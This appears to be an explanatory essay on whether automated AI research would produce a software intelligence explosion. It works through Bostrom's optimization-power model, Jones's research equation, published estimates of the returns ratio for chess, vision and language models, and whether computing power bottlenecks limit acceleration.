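One way to avoid these problems is to fix a result and measure the computing power, money or time needed to achieve it, all of which have natural units. In chess, we can estimate how much computing power a program needs to play as well as a particular opponent. The answer is the same whether we use ratings or odds, because players who are equal on one scale are equal on the other. These estimates can also provide the output side of a returns ratio, even for chess programs.

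Many economic models of AI progress use efficiency as their measure, because software that does the same research with half the computation is twice as efficient, whatever scale is used for intelligence. Ord points out that such models describe an efficiency explosion and leave out gains in intelligence itself. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

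The method works only for results that both the old and new systems can achieve. If the old system could never solve a problem, however much computing it had, we can't compare how much computing the two systems need. The answer also depends on the result we choose, because new software might need a hundredth as much computing as the old for one task and half as much for another.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, instead asks how much additional research labor, adjusted for quality, a rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index provides. He concludes that a moderate rise has recently provided a lot. The added labor is meaningful even though a point on the index has no meaning of its own. Whether each point adds more labor than the last still depends on how Epoch AI spaced the points, but the amount of labor AI adds each year does not depend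 on that spacing.

Progress can also be measured by how long people would have taken to make it without AI. Ord gives the example of AI that speeds up research tenfold, so that each year brings as much progress as people alone would have made in a decade. Estimating how long people would have taken is difficult, but it doesn't require assigning a number to intelligence. If AI-assisted research makes one decade's worth of this progress in a year and the next decade's worth in six months, progress has accelerated, whatever scale is used to measure it.

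## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it slow down?

Good gave no reason to think that each new machine would be as large an improvement as the one before. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, added the premise that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he called the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, if the first machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, so can every later machine, and intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

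Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to get far beyond human level. The thesis could also be about programming ability instead of intelligence, as long as better programmers can build still better programmers and programming ability correlates with other abilities that people care about.

He thinks the most serious obstacle of this kind may be diminishing returns, where each gain is smaller than the last. His reply rests mainly on one example. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement. He adds that many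 of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability.

The thesis also leaves out time. Forty-nine generations could take four years or four centuries. We need an equation for the rate of improvement to find out whether progress speeds up.

### Effort divided by resistance

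In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. The equation is true by definition, so whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how optimization power and recalcitrance change.

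Suppose a machine does all the work of improving itself, with an effort proportional to its intelligence. If resistance to improvement stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance falls as intelligence rises, it grows faster still. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, pointed out that resistance might instead rise with intelligence. If it rises in proportion, the machine gains about the same amount of intelligence every year.

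Bostrom's example assumes that resistance falls. At first, people work on a machine with constant effort and double its intelligence every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as much intelligence as the last for the same effort, so resistance halves each time. Eventually the machine contributes as much work as the people do, and its contribution then grows with its intelligence. The next three doublings take 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months. Intelligence grows a thousandfold shortly before 18 months have passed since the machine matched the people's contribution, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

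Thorstad replies that history supports neither of the assumptions behind falling resistance. Hardware capacity doubled regularly, but that doesn't mean machine intelligence did. The research effort wasn't constant either. He cites an estimate that keeping chips on their doubling schedule took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that resistance has been rising and that, if so, Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

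Thorstad is right that Bostrom's assumption of constant effort is too generous. But Thorstad's figure measures the effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip, while Bostrom defines resistance as the effort needed to add one unit. With a doubling every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. The effort per doubling rose about 18-fold over that period, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000, rather than the three million that Bostrom's assumption requires. Resistance to improving hardware, in Bostrom's sense, therefore still fell steeply. This does not affect Thorstad's other doubt, about whether intelligence kept up with hardware.

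Bostrom also expected low resistance to improvement because a machine near human level could quickly read everything on the internet, run on much more hardware, or benefit from one last missing insight. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, includes the objection that developers would make these easy improvements long before a machine reached human level. Today's language models support this objection, since companies train them on much of the internet from the start.

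### The research equation

It is easier to avoid this confusion between units and doublings with Charles Jones's model of research. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology. Here it stands for the quality of AI software, such as how much research the software can do with a given amount of computing power.
- **dA/dt** is the speed at which A rises.
- **L** is the number of researchers, counted in units of equal ability.
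- **δ** (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- **λ** (lambda) measures duplication. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^λ. This is a factor of 2 if λ is 1, but only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers then repeat one another's work or get in one another's way.
- **β** (beta) measures rising difficulty. If β is 0, a fixed team improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth halves each time A doubles.

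Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ / A^β, which rises with the number of researchers and falls as discoveries accumulate.

When the researchers are human, better technology doesn't automatically produce more of them. If β is above 0, a team of fixed size therefore improves its technology by a smaller percentage each year. Steady percentage growth requires the staff to keep growing. For example, if λ/β is 0.5 and a field's staff grows by 4 percent a year, its technology eventually grows by 2 percent a year.

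### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, the amount of research labor is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power available for research. If new software does twice as much work per chip, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

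dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while rising difficulty divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up if the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1, slows down if r is below 1, and continues at the same percentage rate if r is exactly 1.

The returns ratio, r, is the number of times that A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that a field has used a million researcher-years and that λ is 1. Doubling the total takes another million researcher-years, and doubling it again takes two million. If r is 1, the workforce has also doubled by the end of the first doubling, so the second takes no longer than the first. If r is 2, the workforce has quadrupled, so the second doubling takes half as long. As Tadepalli explains, each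 round of progress then expands the workforce by more than enough to offset the extra work that the next round requires.

This is the test for a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with hardware and human staff held fixed. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), such an explosion could be especially fast because no one would have to manufacture more chips first.

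The link between better software and more labor is simplest when AI needs less compute to run, because the same computers can then run more AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also considers software that reduces the compute needed for training. The same computers can then train a more capable system, which gives a company better researchers rather than more of them. The paper assumes that an improvement in training efficiency raises the effective number of researchers in the same proportion, but calls this assumption "potentially questionable". The assumption understates the gain if no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one.

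Switching from human researchers to AI could itself cause a large jump in the pace of research, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. The returns ratio determines whether the pace keeps rising after that jump or starts to fall.

### Why a small difference in r matters

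Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of A after full automation takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | First four doublings (months) | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.9 | 12, 13.0, 14.0, 15.1 | 24 months | 14.5 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 months | 10 years |
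| 1.1 | 12, 11.3, 10.6, 9.9 | 6.8 months | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 16 days | 3.3 years |

A small difference in r decides the outcome because its effect compounds with every doubling. The first three doublings take 39 months if r is 0.9 and 34 months if it is 1.1, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. By the tenth doubling, progress is half as fast as at the start if r is 0.9, and nearly twice as fast if it is 1.1.

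The table also shows that self-improvement can speed up only slightly after r passes the threshold. When r is 1.1, a thousandfold improvement takes more than three quarters of the time it would take at a constant rate.

The returns ratio determines whether progress speeds up, but λ also affects how quickly it does. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but the doublings take 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months instead of 12, 8.5 and 6. Chan and colleagues consider a faster case, with λ at 1.40, β at 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after roughly 17 months. A λ above 1 means researchers help one another more than they duplicate work, which Jones's model normally rules out.

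All these calculations hold r constant, but Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. Benthall makes a similar point about prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. No system can be more than perfectly accurate or calculate faster than its hardware allows. Because of these limits, acceleration must end at some point, though not necessarily soon.

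The letter r has another meaning in some papers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. Both quantities equal 1 at the threshold but differ elsewhere. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes φ in place of 1 − β, so the condition for acceleration becomes φ + λ > 1.

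### Harder problems against more researchers

Critics of the singularity often argue that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He points out that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AIs doing research would face it just as people do. He argues that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

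But the workforce compounds over the same cycles. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. Each time the software doubles in quality, the average researcher adds only 71 percent as much to the growth rate as before. There are now twice as many researchers, however, so the growth rate is 1.41 times as high and progress still accelerates. If β is 2, the average researcher adds only a quarter as much after each doubling, so the growth rate halves even with twice as many researchers.

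The history of chips shows how much the source of researchers matters. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. People had to supply that effort, because better chips did not produce more engineers. If each doubling had also doubled the research workforce, the workforce would have grown much faster than the effort required, leaving aside the factories and other things that chipmaking needs.

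Feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration either. In the table's first row, AI does all the research and every improvement goes straight back into the workforce, but each doubling still takes twice as long as the last. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a simple example of feedback that leaves the growth rate unchanged. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests 2 of them, so its inputs grow by 1 percent. With 400 units of input, it produces 40 and reinvests 4, so its inputs again grow by 1 percent. To grow by 2 percent, it would need to produce 80 and reinvest 8.

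Most actual feedback is much weaker than this, because a product usually helps with only a small part of the work of improving it. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its working time and makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast.

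*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for such partial feedback by multiplying the return to research, r, by two other numbers: how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and how strongly AI capabilities respond to more efficient algorithms. For self-improvement to speed up, the product of all three must be above 1. In the simple case of full automation, both extra numbers are 1, so only r matters. If a 1 percent gain in capability added only 0.5 percent to research effort, and the other number stayed at 1, r would have to be above 2.

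Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability and has a returns ratio for each. Both ratios must be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion, and the lower one eventually determines its speed. Other feedback loops make acceleration easier. For example, AI might design better chips, and a richer economy could pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of such loops overcomes diminishing returns.

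### When more people meant more ideas

Human history may contain a loop of this kind. The economist Michael Kremer modeled it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Any number of people can use the same idea, so a larger population should make faster technological progress because it has more people to think of ideas. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's view that the level of technology limits how many people the world can support. More people then produce more ideas, which support more people. In Kremer's model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size for most of history, so each doubling should take about half as long as the one before.

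Forethought's rounded figures show the pattern over the last two thousand years:

| Growth in world population | Approximate dates | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million to 400 million | 0 to 1100 | 1,100 |
| 400 million to 800 million | 1100 to 1760 | 660 |
| 800 million to 1.6 billion | 1760 to 1900 | 140 |
| 1.6 billion to 3.2 billion | 1900 to 1960 | 60 |
| 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion | 1960 to 2000 | 40 |

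World population is a single series, and many other things changed along with it, so Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those that started with larger populations had faster technological change and population growth, as his model predicts.

The acceleration was less regular than the table suggests. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) uses population figures from Kremer. In these figures, the population doubled from 50 million to 100 million between 1000 and 500 BC, but did not double again until about AD 600. The second doubling took more than twice as long as the first, although the model predicts that it should have been faster. The figures are also uncertain. According to a paper hosted by Equitable Growth, historical population estimates can agree with one another without being correct.

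Kremer found that this loop held only until about 1950, after which the population's growth rate was no longer roughly proportional to its size. Thorstad cites as a warning a 1960 model of the earlier trend, which predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. It is actually a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Technology kept improving, but people used the gains to become richer and had fewer children, so better technology no longer brought a matching rise in the number of potential inventors.

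A company can run more copies of an AI researcher as soon as the AI's software becomes more efficient, so AI's loop would not depend on family size. But to sustain the loop, the company would have to keep using those copies for research instead of selling their services to customers. Kremer's loop added more minds of about the same ability, so it is a precedent for a larger workforce overcoming diminishing returns, but not for researchers who become more able with each generation.

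## Do new ideas get harder to find faster than researchers get better?

If AI did all its own research on a fixed stock of computers, progress would speed up only if the returns ratio, r, were above 1. No field has worked this way, so economists estimate r from research that people have done. In most fields they have studied, a researcher today achieves less than a researcher did a few decades ago. This decline can happen even when r is far above 1, though critics treat it as evidence against a singularity.

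### Chips, drugs and crops

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares how fast various technologies improved with how much research went into them. It defines research productivity as a technology's annual percentage growth divided by the number of "effective researchers" working on it. If ideas were not getting harder to find, research productivity would stay constant.

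The number of effective researchers measures research spending, adjusted for wages. Bloom and colleagues calculate it by dividing spending on research by researchers' wages, so a laboratory that spends $10 million a year when researchers earn $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, even if it employs only 40 people. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, notes that research spending also covers things like equipment and materials.

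Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad's figure of an 18-fold rise in research effort from 1971 to 2014 comes from their work. Over that period, research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its original level, halving about every ten years.

Thorstad gives two more cases. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Developed countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet crop yields were growing 15 percent more slowly, so each dollar of research bought only about half as much growth.

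### The argument from harder ideas

Thorstad expects the same decline in AI research, since the chips it runs on are a prime example of it. He thinks AI systems doing research would face the same hard problems as people, but he grants them one advantage. Human research slows down partly because people have more and more to learn, and machines are good at handling large amounts of knowledge. He also accepts that the decline may not matter much for a modest advance on current AI, but he objects to claims of growth over many orders of magnitude.

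Thorstad's claim is about how much a fixed amount of research achieves. He says in a footnote that it doesn't address how much research AI systems could supply. The case for acceleration depends on that supply, because better AI would mean more research.

A field can need far more research and still have a high r, as happened with chips. From 1971 to 2014, output doubled every two years, or about 21.5 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings. When output and effort both grow steadily, r is the number of output doublings divided by the number of effort doublings, so for chips it was about 5.

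We can't calculate this ratio from the fall in research productivity alone, because r also depends on how much the technology improved. Suppose the number of transistors on a chip had grown at a steady rate but doubled only twice in those 43 years, while research effort still rose 18-fold. Research productivity would have fallen to an eighteenth in this case too, but r would have been about 0.5.

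An r of 5 for chips doesn't mean that AI research has a similar r. The number of transistors is a generous measure of progress, and a measure that grew more slowly, such as the usefulness of computers, would give a lower r. Past returns also may not last. Thorstad notes that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others thought it already had.

The drug figures are much less favorable to acceleration. They count drugs, not percentage growth, and when each new drug costs more than the average of the earlier ones, doubling total research spending less than doubles the total number of drugs. This puts r below 1. Later drugs may be more valuable than earlier ones, which would raise r, and some of the extra cost may come from clinical trials rather than a shortage of good ideas. Even so, a large increase in research would probably bring a much smaller increase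 in new drugs. The crop figures don't settle the matter, because they measure how much growth slowed but not how fast yields grew. For r to reach 1, yields would have had to grow about as fast as research spending, or roughly 2.4 percent a year.

For the American economy as a whole, r is even lower. Economists measure its technology by how much it produces from a given amount of labor and capital. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32 for the economy, and Epoch AI got about 0.25 when it tried to reproduce the result.

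Ideas became harder to find in all these cases, yet r ranged from about 0.25 to 5. Thorstad is right to expect the same difficulty in AI research, but it doesn't by itself mean that AI progress would slow down. We need estimates of r for software to tell whether it would.

### Estimates for software

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied its progress from 2013 to 2024. Stockfish's developers estimate how many rating points each update adds, and the researchers converted these points into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value is probably a little below 1 but could be above it.

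For most other software, researchers know only the average rate of progress over several years, so nobody can check whether the model fits the data. Epoch AI reports central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, each based on one such average. None of the results is statistically significant, and Epoch AI gives more weight to the one for chess.

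In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision and language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson compared growth in AI's efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden chose a wide range of values around an estimate for computer vision. Tadepalli published the most recent estimate in October 2026, comparing improvements in AI's efficiency with the growth of staff at leading AI companies.

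| Source | r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Chess program and tests of proposed changes |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision and published papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models and published papers |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Eth and Davidson | No single value | 1–4 | Efficiency in several fields and number of researchers |
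| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | AI efficiency and company staff |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. The estimates are also less independent than they appear in the table. Several use the same computer vision data, Ho worked on both the chess estimate and the two based on papers, and Davidson worked on both of Forethought's.

The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95 percent intervals, and Ho and Whitfill's are 90 percent intervals, but Davidson and Houlden's range is an assumption. Their model uses log-uniform distributions, in which r is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. If r is distributed this way from 0.4 to 3.6, it has a 58 percent chance of being above 1. The model's 60 percent chance that AI progress would accelerate therefore follows almost entirely from the range they chose.

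### How the choice of data changes the answer

Tadepalli estimates r by dividing the yearly doublings in AI software efficiency by the yearly doublings in staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, and staff almost 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings, which gives an r of 1.07. If staff had grown just over 2.5-fold a year instead, r would have been below 1.

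Staff at the leading companies may not be the right measure of effort. Tadepalli also gives growth rates for two alternatives, and the table below shows what r would be with each.

| Measure of research effort | Doublings per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at leading AI companies | 1.24 | 1.07 |
| Staff plus computing power for experiments | 1.66 | 0.80 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.30 | 4.4 |

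Which researchers to count depends on where the ideas came from. The leading companies have grown much faster than the field as a whole, so counting only their staff gives a smaller estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill note that OpenAI often builds on academic research, which would justify a broader measure. They also note that outside ideas may be less useful to these companies, because an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a very large model.

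Counting papers has similar problems. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models uses papers on language processing, but these models also rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to research on computer vision. Including every computer vision paper would add a lot of research unrelated to language.

Spending can also be a misleading measure of research effort. As Erdil and colleagues explain, doubling the money for a field may not buy twice as much research, because it can drive up prices and bring in less productive researchers. If the real increase in effort behind Moore's law was less than 18-fold for this reason, r for chips was higher than 5. Bloom and colleagues had to drop many technologies because they couldn't measure the effort properly. For example, the price of light fell because of research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't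 know how to add these efforts together.

Progress is no easier to measure than effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how long it took for the efficiency of AI software to double:

- **Image recognition:** 15 months for running a system and 16 months for training one.
- **Translation:** 4 or 6 months for training, depending on the analysis.
- **Games:** 4 months for training a system to play Go, and 25 days for the video game Dota.
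- **Language models:** about 8 months for training, although the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

For language models, Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months. Combined with the figure Tadepalli uses for growth in company staff, this would make r about 1.6. A doubling time of eight months would make it 1.2, and one of four months would make it 2.4.

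AI made rapid progress in all of these fields, and researchers may have studied them for that reason. Eth and Davidson also cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds, which found that nearly half had barely become more efficient at solving very large problems over several decades. If people kept working on those algorithms, r was close to zero.

Economists have the same trouble with whole countries. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate that Chinese productivity grew by 3.6 percent a year from 1978 to 2004 and another that it barely grew. The two differ mainly in their figures for China's output in 1978. An estimate of r for China would be substantial using the first growth rate and close to zero using the second.

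Erdil and colleagues also suggest a basic test of whether a measure of research effort predicts progress better than assuming that effort makes no difference. They find that often no available measure passes. Research may still be useful, because progress and effort may both rise so smoothly that statistics can't connect them. But researchers often can't use the data to tell a good measure of effort from a bad one, so they have to choose largely by judgment.

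### Better ideas or bigger computers?

AI researchers have had more computing power every year, so some of the progress that seems to come from their ideas may come from the added computing power. In a software intelligence explosion, the amount of hardware would stay the same.

Ho and Whitfill tried to separate the two with data on OpenAI. They estimate that about two thirds of the company's research budget goes to computing power and one third to people. If these shares reflect how much each contributes, research effort has doubled about 1.66 times a year. They estimate that training efficiency has grown about threefold a year, or 1.59 doublings. Dividing 1.59 by 1.66 gives an r of about 0.96.

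This figure applies when staff and computing power both grow. On fixed hardware, only the supply of AI researchers would grow, and doubling it would raise total research effort by a third of a doubling. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide every estimate of r by three to see whether software alone could keep accelerating. Their estimate falls from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models. Only the top of the range for language models stays above 1, at 1.07.

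Dividing by three assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of computing power. If they can't, software progress on fixed hardware can't keep accelerating, however high r is. But better software may let the same computers run more experiments, in which case dividing by three is too large an adjustment. Eth and Davidson point out that better software has done this in the past.

### Ideas that only pay off at scale

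A second finding raises similar doubts about the measured progress. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older kinds of AI models with and without particular innovations, then estimated how much each innovation would save in the largest training runs. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6.

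An innovation depends on scale if it saves a larger share of the computing power in bigger training runs. For example, a new design might need half as much computing power as an old one in a small run but a hundredth as much in a huge run. If the runs get bigger every year, the measured efficiency of AI software keeps rising even when nobody has a new idea.

This is a serious problem for predictions of acceleration on fixed hardware, because training runs could no longer grow as they did before. The factor of 2.6 that didn't depend on scale equals about 9 percent a year. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, that rate would put r at only about 0.1.

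That is probably too pessimistic. A fixed stock of computers can still be enormous, and a new design that works best at a large scale would save computing power on it immediately. Fixed hardware would rule out only the additional savings that existing ideas bring as training runs get bigger. The growth rates from 2012 to 2023 combine these savings with the benefits of new ideas, so an r based on all the gains is likely too high for fixed hardware, and one that excludes every gain that depends on scale is likely too low. Finding new designs could be harder, though, because small experiments would understate how useful the best designs are.

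Gundlach and colleagues' finding also concerns the computing power needed to train AI, but the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends more directly on the cost of running them. Tadepalli therefore relies most on another study, of the cost of running openly available models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science. After removing the effect of better hardware, the study found that efficiency grew about 3.2-fold a year. This figure alone would make r about 1.4, but it comes from a few models over a short period.

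Even the cost of running AI depends partly on hardware. Companies can make a model cheaper to run by using more computing power to train it. According to an estimate that Tadepalli cites, a model that needs a tenth of the computing power to run takes 10 to 100 times as much computing power to train. Companies could keep making this trade while they were adding computers, but on fixed hardware they would soon run out of computing power for the training.

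Tadepalli's estimate of r, 1.07, is a weighted average of such figures. The study of running costs gets half the weight, and three estimates of training efficiency get a sixth each. One of those three leaves out gains that depend on scale, and without it r would be about 1.3.

### Why more history may not help

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing records. Companies that had more computing power usually hired more people at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. An experiment could vary one while keeping the other the same.

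They propose, for example, giving researchers computing budgets chosen at random and comparing how much each researcher improves an AI system. If those with small budgets did almost as well as those with large ones, a shortage of computing power would be less likely to prevent acceleration. Other experiments could test whether ideas that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or measure how much past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms.

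Such experiments would be limited by computing power, since testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much as training a leading model, which few organizations can afford. The equation behind r may also be wrong for an intelligence explosion. Charles Jones devised it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply the number of researchers many times over within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, but in practice they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. One reader of Ho and Whitfill's article suggested directly studying the obstacles to automating AI research, such as AI systems' difficulty in learning from few examples.

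In the same year as the proposal, Gundlach and colleagues published an experiment of roughly this kind, in which they retrained older models. It tested ideas that people had already found, so it doesn't measure how quickly researchers would find new ones on fixed hardware. Tadepalli's estimate from October 2026 still relies on past growth rates, which were measured over different periods. The staff figure begins in late 2022, while the figure for running costs covers April 2024 to November 2025. In Tadepalli's simulations, where acceleration also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether AI progress would accelerate, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 percent.

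## What besides intelligence limits the pace of research?

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People spend 90 of them on work that AI could take over, and the other 10 waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI does its part a hundred times as fast, the 90 days shrink to 0.9, and the project takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times as fast as before. Even infinitely fast AI would only raise this to ten times. But if AI worked a hundred times as fast and the experiment took one day instead of ten, the project would run more than 50 times as fast as it did originally.

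Speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole only so far, because the other parts still take time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In research, experiments can be the bottleneck. In the simple test for acceleration, where r must be above 1, AI supplies everything that research needs except a fixed stock of computers to run on. If research also needs something that AI can't supply, progress may stop accelerating even when r is well above 1.

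### How easily can one input replace another?

The example assumes that nothing can replace the ten-day experiment. In practice, a team might run a shorter one, or think harder about which experiment to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another.

Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to computing power. A company that wants the same amount of research for the least money will then use four times as much computing power per researcher if σ is 2, twice as much if σ is 1, and about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, the company will change nothing, because it needs researchers and computing power in fixed proportions, just as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road.

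When σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of one input brings only a limited gain, because the scarce input eventually sets the pace. Ho and Whitfill's estimate that OpenAI spends about two thirds of its research budget on computing power shows how much this matters. If computing power stayed fixed while AI supplied unlimited researchers, total research effort could grow by at most the following factors:

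| σ | Ceiling on research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | No gain |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

The ceiling is 1.5 to the power σ/(1−σ), where 1.5 is one divided by computing power's share of the budget. Increasing σ from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the ceiling from 1.5 to about 38, so a σ below 1 does not rule out a long burst of progress. When σ is exactly 1 there is no ceiling, which is the case Ho and Whitfill had in mind when they divided their estimates of r by three.

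### Can researchers replace computing power?

Epoch AI once wrote that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on having both experiments and insight, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period while wages rose, and Whitfill and Wu asked how much more computing power the companies used per employee as a result.

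The two versions of their analysis gave opposite answers. In the first, σ was 2.58, which means that when labor became twice as expensive relative to computing power, companies used about six times as much computing power per employee. Researchers and computing power would then be good substitutes. In the second, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

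The first version measures what researchers have to work with by total computing power, while the second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading model. Suppose a company gets 100 times as much computing power, but its largest model also needs 100 times as much. Its researchers have 100 times the resources by the first measure but no more than before by the second, because they can run only the same number of these experiments, each at a far higher cost. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, as buyers do when they can't easily do without the thing that is getting more expensive.

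If σ is above 1, acceleration on fixed hardware depends on r, as before. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then produce an intelligence explosion without AI.

Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the matter. The data contain only 27 observations, one per company per year. The researchers also had no direct figures for how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

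The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when the data start in 2020. It fell to 0.89, below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the cost of computing power differently.

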